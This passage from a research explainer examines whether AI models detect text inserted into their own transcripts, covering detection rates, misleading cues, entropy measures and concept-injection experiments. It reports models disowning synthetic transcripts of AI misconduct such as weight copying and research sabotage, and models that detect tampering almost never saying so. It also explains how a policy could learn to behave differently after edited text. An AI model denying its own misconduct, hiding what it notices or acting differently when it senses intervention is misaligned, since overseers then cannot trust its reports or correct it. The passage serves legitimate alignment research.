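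| Argues against the usual choice | 1.7 | 32.4 |

An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a detection rate of 20% to 54%. The small effect of style on resistance almost disappears in a second analysis that accounts for some questions being easier to resist than others. So for Opus 4.5, style mainly drives detection, and disagreement with the content mainly drives resistance. The other two Claude models show the same pattern, but Gemini 3 Flash doesn't. Rewriting the text had no effect on whether Gemini detected it, and text that went against Gemini's usual choice multiplied the odds of detection by 3.7.

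Two further tests changed detection and resistance by very different amounts. When the writer of the insertions saw five of Opus 4.5's natural answers as examples, detection fell from 34% to 6% for thinking, from 35% to zero for answers and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Resistance fell less. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, resistance to altered thinking rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while balanced detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Opus 4.5 blamed the question or described the inserted view as its own mistake, in one case as "overthinking".

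### Other clues in the text

A model can also answer correctly about authorship for reasons that have little to do with recognizing its own writing. The altered thinking appeared in a visible block because the closed models' interfaces don't let users prefill the hidden reasoning. Opus 4.5 cited unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging altered thinking, mostly this block, which it rarely produces for casual questions.

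The block may not be the real cause, though, because untouched responses in the published examples open with the same kind of block. Opus 4.5 accepted every control as its own, so if all the controls opened that way, the block alone can't explain the detections. The reason a model gives may differ from what affected its answer.

Longer transcripts contain more such clues. In one set of tests, six models produced transcripts of coding tasks, simulated agent tasks and ordinary chats and then judged which transcripts were their own. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the models with one wording of the question.

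| Model | Coding | Agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 |

Each model did well where the other did badly, whereas a general ability to recognize one's own text should show up in all three columns. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason first lowered its coding score to 52.2% but helped it on the preference questions.

Models use task success as one clue to whether they wrote a transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 claimed successful coding transcripts as their own more often than failed ones. When shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini replied, "I remember the whole thinking process." This bias can look like self-recognition. If a model succeeds on 70% of its tasks and other models succeed on 40%, it can get a balanced accuracy of (70 + 60)/2 = 65% by labeling every successful transcript as its own and every failed one as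 another model's.

Formatting can also reveal who wrote a turn. Inspect, the researchers' evaluation software, added a hidden tag with an encoded message number to GPT-5.2's turns when it reloaded saved transcripts. The tag didn't appear in the transcript viewer, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence, and removing it shifted the model's answers on chats by 24 percentage points. On coding transcripts, the shift was 8.5 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance with 47 transcripts in each condition.

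The researchers gave models parts of 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as copying its own weights or sabotaging research. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts of misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself to use as a control, so it is unknown how often the model would have disowned those. A model that denies all misconduct would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to such blanket denial on the coding transcripts, where it disowned nearly all of them, including most of its own successful ones.

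### What changes inside the model

These tests all ask the model a question, but G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition without asking one. They measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities as the models read their own answers and those of other models. Each of five chat models had its lowest entropy on its own text. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

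Part of the explanation is surprise. A token to which the model gave probability $p$ has surprise $S=-\ln p$, and for tokens that the model samples itself, the average surprise equals the entropy $H$. When G. and Lindsey appended tokens of varying probability to a text, the change in entropy at the next position followed roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

with a similar $a$ in every setting. An unexpectedly surprising token makes the model less certain about what follows. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative at the start of a chat answer, where the model becomes more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Shifting the model's internal representation of surprise also changed its entropy, so the relation is at least partly causal.

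In the earlier example, the policy stops with probability 0.80, goes on with 0.19 and writes "Wait" with 0.01. The entropy is 0.54 nats and the surprise of a forced "Wait" is 4.6 nats, so the excess over the entropy is about 7.5 times the entropy. But a "Wait" that the policy had sampled itself would have the same surprise, so this signal measures how improbable a token is, not whether it was inserted.

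A prefill can raise the entropy of a model's continuation even when the same model wrote the prefill. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct tends to settle on a topic before the first token. G. and Lindsey started its answer with "Haggis is", which the same model had written when asked about haggis. The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when those words followed the question about haggis. This happened in all eight subject areas tested, while the base model showed the reverse.

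The model could also report such prefills when instructed to look for them. In five subject areas, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the answer was complete, the researchers replaced the stored representation of the open question with that of the specific one, so that "haggis" seemed to fit the prompt. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, so the verdict depends on comparing the answer with a stored trace of the prompt. The verdict did not change when the researchers applied only the part of this change that lay along the surprise and entropy directions. The explicit report therefore uses a different mechanism from the change in confidence that occurs without instruction.

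*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar comparison in Anthropic's Claude models. The experimenter asks a model which word comes to mind when it reads a sentence, but inserts a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. In the next turn, the experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that word. Models typically say it was an accident.

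Lindsey then tried to make the forced word look intended. He estimated a pattern of internal activity for "bread" from a prompt asking about bread, and added this pattern while Claude Opus 4.1 read the sentence, before the forced reply. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model disowned the word less often, but only when he added the pattern in layers slightly past the middle of the network. In one example, it accepted the word and invented a reason for having thought of it. The pattern for the forced word had more effect than one for an unrelated word, and adding it after the reply had no similar effect. The model's answer thus seems to depend on its internal activity before the word appeared, as well as on the text.

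Noticing a planted pattern directly was harder. When Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that he might plant one and asked what it noticed, it noticed the pattern in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without a planted pattern, it never reported one.

### What a cue allows a policy to learn

Models that can detect inserted text rarely mention it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in conversations from public datasets and tested 14 models. When asked to rate how suspicious a turn was, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a replaced turn a higher score than an untouched one about 80% of the time. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in under 1% of its replies. A trainer who finds no remarks about edits in the rollouts therefore has little evidence that the policy hasn't adapted to them.

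The learning rule changes what the policy writes after a given context, so a policy can adapt to anything in the context that distinguishes edited from unedited text. In the stop example, "Wait" appears with probability 0.81 when the program is running and 0.01 when it isn't. If the program runs in half the rollouts, it is running in about 99% of those where "Wait" appears at that point. A policy could then learn to stop early again after "Wait", where another forced continuation is likely, and keep its usual behaviour elsewhere. Theory predicts this adaptation when it earns more reward.

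Testing only without edits could miss such behaviour, while testing only with edits could misrepresent how the model ordinarily behaves. If the model behaves differently after inserted text, the benefits of training could also be limited. A skill practised after an expert's opening might depend on the expert's style, and G. and Lindsey warn that a model prefilled with good reasoning is in an unfamiliar state. But Setlur and colleagues' results with Qwen-written prefixes show that a foreign style doesn't always prevent transfer.

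Trainers can weaken the cues by keeping formatting identical and imitating the policy's natural answers, as in the test where five examples nearly eliminated detection. They can also edit less often. If the program replaced only one stop in a hundred, "Wait" would appear with probability 0.018 instead of 0.01, and seeing it would raise the chance that the program is running from 50% to just 64%. But far fewer rollouts would then receive the edit.

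### Where the ability comes from

All these experiments test finished models or saved checkpoints. None compares training on edited rollouts with training on unedited ones, so they don't show that training on edited rollouts produced the ability to detect insertions.

Models can develop some recognition of their own text without on-policy training. G. and Lindsey compared four stages of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The difference in entropy between its own text and other models' text was essentially absent before chat training. It appeared after off-policy supervised training, but only in the assistant's turns. Off-policy training on preferences between pairs of answers extended it to other formats, and reinforcement learning widened it.

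Claude's case is less clear. Lindsey writes that Anthropic trains its models to withstand prefills meant to change their character or bypass refusals, which may have taught them to notice text that is out of character. He told Transformer, in *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, that noticing planted concepts "emerged without training", but that is a different ability from recognizing a forced word. Peng and colleagues trained the same starting model with and without insertions, which allows a cleaner comparison. Asking both versions who wrote an inserted passage would show whether training with insertions had improved detection as well as resistance.
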